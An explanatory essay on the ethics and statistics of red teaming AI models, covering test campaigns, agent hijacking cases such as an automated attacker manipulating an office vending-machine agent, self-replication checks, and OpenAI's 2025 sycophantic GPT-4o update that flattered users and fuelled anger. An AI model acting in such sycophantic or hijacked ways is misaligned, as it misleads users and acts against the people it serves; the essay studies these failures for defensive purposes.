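# The ethics of red teaming AI models before and after deployment

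## What is AI red teaming, and who does it when?

AI red teaming is structured adversarial testing in which people, or AI models working on their behalf, try to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that its developer can find and reduce its faults. Most of it concerns large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, increasingly, operate other software. The 2023 United States executive order on AI, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" and added that testers often work under controlled conditions, with the developer's help. The flaws include harmful or discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour, and openings for deliberate misuse.

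In practice, people use the term more loosely. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the *GPT-4 System Card*, its 2023 safety report for the model, that it had used the term to cover stress testing and boundary testing for simplicity, and that clearer terms would help to avoid false assurances. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made a similar complaint. Coaxing a chatbot with clever wording is closer to software stress testing than to a simulated break-in, and a law that required red teaming without a shared definition would leave each company to decide what the law meant.

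### How it differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts that evaluators put to every model in the same form. In April 2024 the industry group MLCommons released one that scored each model using more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, compares benchmarks with red teaming. Benchmark scores allow comparison between models, but the list of prompts is hard to update. A red-teamer who notices that one kind of request gets through can spend the rest of the day on it, but that freedom makes it hard to compare one exercise with the next.

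Ordinary quality testing checks whether a system works for people who use it as intended. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a page of guidance for software developers, recommends adversarial tests alongside quality testing, to catch misuse and high-risk interactions that it may not expose. An audit usually compares an organisation's conduct or records with a stated standard, which doesn't require attacking anything. OpenAI's description of its work with outsiders separates reviews of how the company evaluates and interprets risk, which are close to auditing, from sessions in which experts probe a model directly, which are red teaming.

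### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, which used blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators posed as attackers of classified systems and reported weaknesses to fix. In the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work.

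Language models became part of red teaming around 2022. OpenAI brought in outside experts that year to test DALL-E 2, an image generator. Google DeepMind had one language model write questions for another, called Gopher, while a scoring program picked out the harmful replies. Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from an industry body of AI developers, reports that the first model wrote about 500,000 questions, which drew offensive replies at least as well as human-written ones. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to attack eight models.

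Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has lost part of the military practice it came from. Military red teams challenged a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly attack a model they have already built. In their view, red teaming should begin at the start of a project by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. Few published exercises start that early. The following paragraphs describe the narrower practice that developers follow.

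### One campaign, step by step

A red-teaming campaign starts with a choice of which harms to test for. Internal staff usually draw up the first list, because they have seen the early test results and know what they expect the model to be able to do. Threat modelling then narrows a broad topic such as cybersecurity to specific risks by working out who might cause what harm, to whom and how. An open-ended brief suits a new model whose faults nobody can list yet, while a targeted one suits a known danger. Ofcom gives the example of a platform with many young users that wants to know whether its planned chatbot will produce pornographic content. Testers may also look for harms that involve no malicious user, for instance by checking whether a plain request for health tips can bring up material that promotes eating disorders.

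Whom to recruit depends largely on which harms are being tested for. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI prioritised expertise in the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, while experience with misinformation and biased images mattered more for DALL-E 3. They also consider age, gender, location and language relevant. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI acknowledges falling short on this diversity, since its testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries and long academic or industry careers, which probably shaped the risks they noticed. For GPT-4o, a later model, OpenAI reports more than 100 external testers, covering 45 languages and 29 countries, in its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Diversity among testers matters for more than fairness in hiring, because a group not represented among them may suffer harms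 that no tester thinks to look for.

The developer also decides which version of the system the testers get. A version without safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that hold back harmful behaviour) shows what the model can do if those measures fail, though it can be awkward to use and differ from what the public will use. A version with some or all of the planned safeguards lets testers attack the safeguards themselves. Only the released product has everything in place, including abuse detection and account bans, but Ahmad and colleagues note that by then users have it too.

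Probing can be manual, automated or a mixture, and it can be slow. Ofcom reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 crowdworkers. Red teaming can also draw on specialists. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, taught them to jailbreak its models (get past the safeguards with crafted inputs), and gave them a secure interface without the monitoring that ordinary users face.

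Someone must then judge the outputs. The common measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the specified harm. Six successes in 200 attempts give a rate of 3%. The rate depends heavily on which attempts the testers choose to make, and mild and severe failures count equally unless the testers also grade severity. ActiveFence, a company that sells such testing, has used a five-point scale that separates a real refusal from a reply that is harmless only because the model failed to understand the request. The distinction matters because a more capable successor might understand the request. Some outputs fall under no existing policy, so the developer has to decide what the model should do.

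Testers write up each finding, usually with the input, the output, the category of harm, a risk level and the reasons for it. The developer can respond by retraining the model, adding filters, restricting access or holding back the release. OpenAI limited the release of Voice Engine, which imitates voices, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse. Experts told Ofcom that some firms are so eager to deploy that they skip these fixes, which is why critics call red teaming theatre.

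After developers fix a weakness, testers need to attack the system again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did this with OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the institute probed them again. The two met roughly every week, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Developers also turn old findings into permanent tests. When testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering, OpenAI built a safeguard and an automated check for any departure from the approved voices.

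### Why the model and the product need separate tests

GPT-4 is the best-documented early case. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red team the model in August 2022, and gave them early versions as well as versions with safeguards still in development. The system card says there were more than 50 experts, while the Frontier Model Forum says there were 41. Microsoft, which wanted to build GPT-4 into its products, learned of the model that October and ran two rounds of red teaming itself.

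In the first round, more than 20 Microsoft specialists, from lawyers to security engineers, probed the model without Microsoft safeguards to find as many failure modes as they could. The company also gave a few national security experts access and interviewed them afterwards. In the second round, more than 50 specialists attacked Bing Chat, the search chatbot that Microsoft was building on GPT-4, with its safeguards switched on. In weekly sprints, they picked priority features to test, documented what went wrong and passed their findings to the teams responsible for measuring and fixing the problems. They found new risks beyond those identified in the first round.

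Microsoft's account does not name those new risks, so it is hard to say how serious they were, but running both rounds still makes sense. Testers who see only the finished product cannot tell how much its harmless answers depend on a filter in front of the model. They also need to test the product because the search function, user accounts and interface can add risks that the bare model does not have. One model may also be used in dozens of products with different users, which is why firms such as Snap test their own applications even when the model's developer has already tested the model.

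A later case shows the second kind of fault. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker. Combining them with a technique for hijacking the agent produced an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. Tests of the language model alone could not have found this attack. OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

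Outsiders learn about most pre-release testing through the system card, the report on testing and risks that a developer publishes with a model. The GPT-4 card compares an early version with the launch version, lists the risk areas, and describes the testers, the safeguards and the remaining weaknesses. It also includes a preliminary test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet. The card states that it is not comprehensive and that its examples are cherry-picked, so readers see only what the developer selected. A card is most useful when it states which version the testers had and when they had it.

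### Who tests, and at what stage

Most testing still happens inside the companies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. Internal teams get the model first, and they can do work that legal worries or trade secrets prevent outsiders from doing. Contractors make the teams larger. Meta used 350 people on Llama 2, of whom about 20 were on its internal team. Government institutes bring knowledge of national security. Academic groups study how attacks work, and non-profits sometimes test without an invitation, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did with six chatbots. A third party can also work inside the developer as an embedded evaluator, with access close to an employee's.

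Bounty hunters earn a reward for each flaw they find. Snap ran a bounty programme for its AI features and was surprised that many of the hunters knew little about AI but still got around the filters through creativity and persistence. That is some reason to open testing to the public as well, as DEF CON did, though members of the public who have only a chat window cannot examine everything that an institute with deep access can.

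OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of that containment. Internal deployment deserves its own tests because a model that employees use for practical work can do damage even if it is never released to the public. Ofcom found that many developers ran one comprehensive round of red teaming before public release, while others tested repeatedly throughout development. Testers can examine the system the public is using only once it has been released.

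### Automated attackers and agents

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) noted that automated attackers tended either to repeat known attacks or to invent new ones that failed. Two years later, OpenAI responded by training a model specifically to attack. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the training as self-play. The attacker earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defending models earn one for resisting and still finishing their original task, so each side has to improve as the other does. The training mainly targeted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read.

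OpenAI compared how well GPT-Red and human testers could attack an older model, GPT-5.1, in scenarios GPT-Red had not been trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. OpenAI produced these figures itself, using its own recreation of an earlier contest, and counting the scenarios each side broke favours whichever side can make more attempts. OpenAI also reports that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, this is good evidence that it resists GPT-Red, even in unfamiliar settings, but weaker evidence that it resists other attackers. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party testers.

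People struggle to keep up without automation mainly because of agents, models that act through tools such as browsers, files and other programs. "The risk surface grows and the blast radius also grows," Nikhil Kandpal, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review in *Meet GPT-Red* (2026). In one trial, GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order new stock worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

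Red teaming an agent requires looking for harmful actions, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes from harmful text. An agent can reply politely while it sends confidential data out through a tool, and a tester who reads only the reply will miss the leak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that testers record every tool call, every use of memory and every message between agents, and specify beforehand which of these channels the attacker can access. It also advises developers to rerun every attack they have found before each new deployment, because a new tool or a change to the agent's instructions can make an agent fail a test it previously passed, even when the model itself stays the same.

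## Why should a developer test before a high-stakes deployment?

Thorough red teaming costs money and can delay a release for weeks. A company might pay for it simply to avoid lawsuits and bad press. On a more demanding view, the company owes the testing to other people, at least before a high-stakes deployment, where failure could cause severe, widespread or irreversible harm. Philosophers and judges worked out the main grounds for this duty long before language models existed, in writing about ships, drugs, barges and factories. These grounds require different amounts of testing, and a developer exempt from one may still be bound by another.

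### Ignorance as a fault

The English mathematician William Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), imagined a shipowner about to send an emigrant ship to sea. The ship was old and often needed repairs, and the owner had heard doubts that it was seaworthy. An overhaul would have been expensive. He talked himself out of his worries by recalling that the ship had survived many storms and by trusting in Providence. When it sank, he collected the insurance. Clifford grants that the owner sincerely believed the ship was sound, but still holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him".

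Clifford then supposes that the ship arrives safely and makes many more voyages. He thinks the owner is just as guilty but hasn't been found out. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives a similar case, in which an engineer must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single heavy transport. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. She leaves it alone and it holds. If only the result mattered, she acted rightly, which few people would accept. That standard also couldn't have guided her, since she had to choose before she knew the result. So a developer can't justify skipping tests by pointing out that its earlier models did no great damage, which is how the shipowner reasoned about past voyages.

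The comparison is imperfect because the shipowner stifled a particular doubt about a particular ship, whereas a developer may have no specific reason to distrust a new model. This difference does little to excuse the developer, since red teams have found faults in so many earlier models that it is sensible to start from doubt. A harder case is a developer that openly says nobody knows whether the model is safe and releases it anyway. This developer hasn't deceived itself, and Clifford accepts that people must often act on probabilities, since acting is how they get better evidence. But a shipowner who knew the ship was rotten and sent it to sea anyway would also have wronged the emigrants, and explaining why requires a different argument.

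### Risk to people who did not agree to it

Hansson argues that it makes a moral difference whether someone trying to earn a fortune risks their own life or someone else's. The emigrants chose to board the ship, but many of the people a model could hurt never use it, such as patients whose records a hospital's AI agent sends to the wrong address, or the victims of an attack that a model helped to plan. Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. The Swedish population as a whole may gain more from the factory than it loses, but the people living nearby bear the entire health burden and receive a small share of the gains.

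Hansson shows that imposing a risk without consent can't always be wrong. If a right not to be killed ruled out every act with some chance of killing, nobody could drive through a town where other people live. If every risk needed everyone's actual consent, residents could veto one another's cars and coal fires until nobody could do anything. Allowing all risks below some fixed probability doesn't help much, because, as the philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out, a theory of rights that forbids stealing even a pin has no principled way to choose that probability.

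A more workable proposal allows exposing people to a risk when it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits them. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone gains from the roads, and drivers accept speed limits and brake inspections in return. Red teaming is like the brake inspection. It doesn't obtain anyone's consent, and it protects nobody unless the developer acts on the results. Still, a company isn't offering strangers fair terms if it exposes them to a danger it hasn't looked for.

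### Who is able to look

The developer has the model before anyone else does, can run it without safeguards, and can retrain it, restrict it or shelve it. People outside the company can do none of this unless the company lets them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, asked how responsible different groups were for addressing 24 risks. For nearly all the risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5, meaning highly or primarily responsible. The people most vulnerable to the risks mostly received a 2 or 3. One respondent explained that developers choose a model's design and default settings, which directly affect what it produces.

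A survey of opinions can't establish a moral duty, and the same experts also rated governments as highly responsible. But the respondent's reason is a good one. Conversely, there is little point in holding people responsible for a danger they can neither see nor reduce. The respondent's reason is strongest for faults in the model itself and weaker for faults that arise in a particular use, where a hospital or a bank may know more than the developer.

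### How much evidence is enough

No amount of evidence proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. The claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wasn't sure they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

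Inductive risk, a term from Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), used studies of dioxin, a pollutant, to show that inductive risk enters research well before the conclusion. In these studies, researchers compare cancer rates in dosed and undosed laboratory animals. If they set a stricter standard of statistical significance, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more real effects, and if they relax it, the reverse happens. To reduce both kinds of error, they need a better test, such as one with more animals.

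A developer that blocks a release whenever a tester reports something odd will hold back some good models, while one that waits for a clear statistical signal will release some bad ones. Smaller decisions matter too, such as which attacks to try and whether to count an ambiguous reply as a failure. Where an error could kill people, the developer has reason to accept more false alarms and pay for better tests. It needs less evidence to release a model that only recommends films.

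Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, two philosophers of science, thought that researchers should leave this weighing to the people who use their results. A red team would then report how often its attacks worked, and executives would decide what to do. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Douglas replies, more practically, that researchers take risks of error inside the study that decision-makers never hear about. An attack success rate, for example, doesn't show which ambiguous replies the testers left out. Some philosophers still limit the problem to policy advice and perhaps to science done in a hurry, a view that the overview article *Inductive Risk* describes as too narrow. Even that view would cover most testing before a release, because testers work to a deadline to advise on a decision.

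A standard that depends on the stakes also gives a developer an opportunity to cheat. *agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to AI agents, warns that a deployer could choose a definition of loss or a margin that favours approval. It proposes declaring the decision rule before reading the results.

### Release as an experiment on society

Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass qualified, but a new bridge of a familiar design would not. Introducing such a technology amounts to an experiment on society, so van de Poel adapted the rules that protect human subjects in research, including the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, into 16 conditions.

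His first condition, which bears most directly on red teaming, is that people should exhaust other reasonable means of learning about a technology's risks, such as laboratory and field tests, before introducing it. What counts as reasonable is debatable, but a developer clearly fails the condition if it releases a model to find out whether criminals can misuse it when it could have hired specialists to try first.

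Most of the other conditions concern the release itself. Someone should monitor its effects, contain any harm, expand it gradually, and be able and willing to stop it. Everyone involved should know who is responsible for what. The people affected should have information, some influence and a way to withdraw, and vulnerable people should get extra protection. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment. Any harm should be reversible or, if it isn't, compensated. Few, if any, AI releases seem to have met all of these conditions, and someone harmed by another person's use of a model has no obvious way to withdraw.

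Van de Poel deliberately doesn't make individual informed consent the test. Nobody can identify everyone a technology may affect, and requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto. People may also be unable to give informed consent, because the facts a sensible person would want may not be known yet. Red teaming can supply some of those facts, so it is worth doing even for users who would happily accept the risk.

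### What negligence law compares, and what it omits

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with a cargo of flour. One question for the court was whether her owner should have kept an attendant on board. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) answered with a formula that compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an injury (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* explains that a defendant who leaves out the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. If a $1,000 inspection would remove a 1% chance of a $500,000 loss, the expected harm is $5,000, so skipping the inspection is negligent. Hand's opinion adds that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbor. It also accepts that precautions have limits, since the attendant must be able to go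 ashore at times.

The comparison favours testing when a modest amount of work could prevent a very large loss. But it requires an estimate of P, the probability of that loss, and a developer that hasn't tested its model has little basis for one. The developer therefore can't justify skipping tests by claiming that P is low.

The formula also adds losses together regardless of who suffers them. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% risk of dying, or release the gas, which would expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% risk. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so anyone who only minimises expected harm must send him. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to, because it would be unfair to the repairman. The usual formula leaves out this unfairness, and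 it also leaves out the fact that one party may save the money while another bears the danger.

*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* proposes comparing people in pairs, starting with the person who would bear the highest burden from a precaution and the person who faces the highest expected loss without it. This method would often strengthen the case for testing AI, because the burden of another month's work is divided among many shareholders and waiting customers, while a failure may ruin one person's life.

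### Why before, and what counts as deployment

Testing before deployment matters more because a developer can't always take a bad model back. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper about biofuels, notes that the idea of an experiment suggests that someone can cancel or adjust it. Developers lose that ability when they publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Once other people have copied the files, the developer can't recall them or switch them off, and skilled users can train away the model's refusals.

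A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot take back stolen data or dangerous instructions that the model has already helped someone obtain. A fault in a widely used model can also harm many people quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. With that many users, a fault that harms one person in 100,000 would harm 5,000 people in the first week.

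Testing just before the public launch can also be too late, since a model can do damage while only employees use it. Employees may start using the model much earlier, sometimes with access to the company's code and before all the safeguards are ready. Outsiders haven't agreed to this risk any more than to the risk from a public product, and they are less able to protect themselves from a model the company hasn't announced.

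Employees have a claim to this testing too. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work and observes that people don't always use technologies as their engineers expected. Staff whose manager tells them to use a new model can't easily withdraw from the experiment. Not every model in a research laboratory needs the full set of tests, because whether internal use is high-stakes depends on what the model can do and what it can access.

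### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can test a good deal and still release a harmful fault, as an ordinary update to ChatGPT shows. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

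OpenAI's usual review included automated tests of skills and personality, and safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. Its own experts also talked to each new model, and a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. The company normally reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new product features, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle. The automated results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable results and decided to launch.

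The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty model for several days.

It is hard to say how much harm the update did in that time. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, cites a magazine report about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argues that the update made the problem much worse but did not start it. Three months later, the journalist Kashmir Hill's reporting on users who had spiralled after talking to a chatbot prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the episode. Accounts like these are good evidence that a sycophantic model can hurt people, but they can't separate the effects of those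 few days from what came before and after.

Unlike Clifford's shipowner, OpenAI did test before launching, and it later called the launch "the wrong call". But the people whose job was to notice such problems had warned it, and it relied on favourable figures instead. Those figures were poor evidence on this point because they measured whether users liked the model, and users tend to like a flattering model. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong answer. Spending another week talking to the uneasy testers would have done little harm, because everyone could have kept using the old version.

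A week after the launch, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a release, relying on testers' judgement even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let users opt in to early trials.

### Delay, real use and the burden of proof

Testing delays people's access to a new model. If the model would help doctors diagnose patients, some patients could die because of the delay, and they haven't agreed to wait. Any weighing of inductive risk has to include them, because a false alarm can hold back a useful model. The objection is stronger when people have no good alternative in the meantime. ChatGPT's users would have lost almost nothing from a delay in April 2025, whereas patients with no alternative might lose a great deal. Most delayed benefits still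 arrive, however, while some harms are permanent. The harm from delay is a good reason to keep tests short when little is at stake and to start them early when a lot is, but a poor reason to skip them before a high-stakes deployment.

Other critics say that developers learn more from real use than from any test, so they should release models in stages. This view has serious support. David Collingridge described a dilemma in which a new technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown, and hard to change by the time they are clear. Van de Poel doubts that better prediction can solve this and prefers gradual introduction, in the spirit of Karl Popper's "piecemeal social engineering". OpenAI likewise concluded from the GPT-4o episode that real use reveals subtle problems that its evaluations miss.

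But van de Poel calls for gradual release only after other reasonable means of learning have been used. A staged release protects people only if failures stay within the stage and someone is measuring the right thing. The A/B test of GPT-4o was a small staged release, and its results were misleading. The first users are also experimental subjects, so an early trial that people knowingly join fits van de Poel's conditions better than one they don't know about. Some releases can't start small, because giving model weights to a few thousand strangers is close to publishing them to everyone.

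Campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction raise a more radical objection. They think a company building something so dangerous should have to prove it safe before going any further. In their view, pre-deployment testing reverses the burden of proof, because development continues until someone demonstrates a danger, and that work falls to charities and public bodies. They add that testing draws money and talent away from the campaign for laws to restrain the companies.

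They are right about how companies can use tests. Hansson explains that in science the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that a new phenomenon exists, which keeps scientific knowledge reliable. He thinks it would be indefensible to make decisions about risk that way, ignoring every early sign of danger that falls short of full proof. OpenAI came close to doing this when it asked whether its testers' impressions alone were enough to stop the GPT-4o update.

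But that fault lies in the decision rule, and developers can use the same tests under a different rule. Since 1962 American drug makers have had to prove, largely through trials, that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. Abolishing the trials would not have moved the burden of proof onto the manufacturers. A developer could likewise be required to show, for each serious risk, that its evidence meets a standard fixed in advance, and to withhold the model if it doesn't.

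This reply answers only part of the objection. If the main danger arises during training or early internal use, a test before public release comes too late. For the worst harms, there may also be no existing test that meets a suitably high standard. A developer in that position has no right to treat the tests it ran as permission to go ahead. Clifford's shipowner had a duty to inspect his ship, and if the inspection had left its soundness in doubt, he would have had a duty to keep it in port.

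## What does a test that finds nothing prove?

Suppose the shipowner has his ship inspected and the inspector finds no rot. The owner now has better evidence that the ship is sound, but how much better depends on how many planks the inspector lifted and whether rot would have shown there. A developer whose red team finds nothing is in much the same position. CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does, so its results show only what happened under particular conditions.

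Testers need to check even a failure before counting it as a finding. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, scored worse than its predecessor on an automated test for hateful content. OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Once testers have ruled out mistakes like this, one reproducible failure shows that the fault exists, however many other attempts the model resisted. A test that finds nothing only limits how common the fault can be.

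### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of requests of some kind, and testers send it *n* independent requests of that kind. It passes each one with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails on 1% of requests will therefore pass a 100-request test with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

To get a limit from this, find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

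(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance, so 3/*n* is called a 95% upper bound. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/*n*, because that probability also depends on what was known before the test.

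After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the public then sends the model 10 million comparable requests, the test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures. Lowering that maximum to 30 would take a million trials without a failure.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

The rule of three gives a limit, but it doesn't show how much more confident a developer should be after the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this by comparing two possibilities, that the model fails at an unacceptable rate *p*ᵤ and that it fails at a lower, acceptable rate *p*ₛ. The odds on the worse possibility after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is bad divided by its probability if the model is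 acceptable. For a clean run of *n* prompts this ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 should not change anyone's opinion, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" to mean the largest change in opinion that a single result can justify on a fixed testing budget. Rescoring the same outputs with a cleverer method can't raise this ceiling.

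AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a failure rate of 0.1% is unacceptable and 0.05% is acceptable. A model with the unacceptable rate is 0.77 times as likely to pass all 520 prompts as a model with the acceptable rate. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should therefore lower the chance of the worse one from 50% to about 44% after a clean run. The same prompts are far more useful for testing for more common failures. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, and the chance of the worse one falls from 50% to about 7%.

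Kaur also asks how many prompts a test needs before a model with a 1% failure rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. The answer is 299, which comes from applying the rule of three in reverse. Both the 0.77 and the 299 are correct, but the 0.77 compares a 0.1% failure rate with half that rate, while the 299 involves only one failure rate. Compared with a model that never fails, the clean run that gave 0.77 would give 0.59, which is still weak evidence. If the acceptable model would fail on 0.5% of prompts, 299 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio of only 0.22.

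The chance that a faulty model passes by luck depends on how rare the fault is and how long the test is. The longest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Chance of passing 2,100 | Chance of passing 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | under 0.1% |
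| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 37% |

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, as Rudner argued with the examples of drugs and belt buckles. Kaur considers a case where releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be either before testing. A clean result then justifies release only if it is at most one hundredth as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. If the test has to distinguish an unacceptable failure rate from half that rate, this takes 915 clean prompts when the unacceptable rate is 1% and about 92,000 when it is 0.01%. For faults rarer than about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean prompts wouldn't halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur recommends looking for another kind of evidence for such faults instead of asking for more prompts.

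In one of Kaur's results, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with a single failure about whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. Kaur acknowledges that at these rates both outcomes favor the better model. The worse model should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure suggests the better model, and none suggests it more strongly. The single failure still proves that the fault exists, so the result doesn't contradict the asymmetry between failures and clean results. If the fault could kill many people, its existence may matter more than whether its rate is 1% or 0.5%.

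### Why a high success rate is not enough

Red teams usually do more than work through a list, and a skilled team may learn a lot from a few attempts. Kaur extends the formula to these teams by replacing the model's failure rates with the rates at which the testing procedure succeeds against an unsafe model and appears to succeed against an acceptable one.

If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A fixed list of prompts would need roughly 4,400 clean responses to give equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio for a clean result is 0.1/0.15, or about 0.67. Five clean campaigns of this kind would provide slightly less evidence than one of the first kind. A developer that reported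 only the 90% success rate against unsafe models would make the two kinds of campaign look equally good.

A campaign can appear to succeed against an acceptable model if its scorer counts harmless replies as failures, as happened with GPT-5.5's translations, or if testers ask for information that is in any textbook. Before relying on a clean result, a developer should therefore try the procedure on a model known to have the fault, to see whether the team would find it, and on an acceptable model, to see how often the team raises a false alarm. Kaur notes that companies routinely build faulty models for reference but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The percentages in these examples are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real red team.

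### When a thousand trials are really a few dozen

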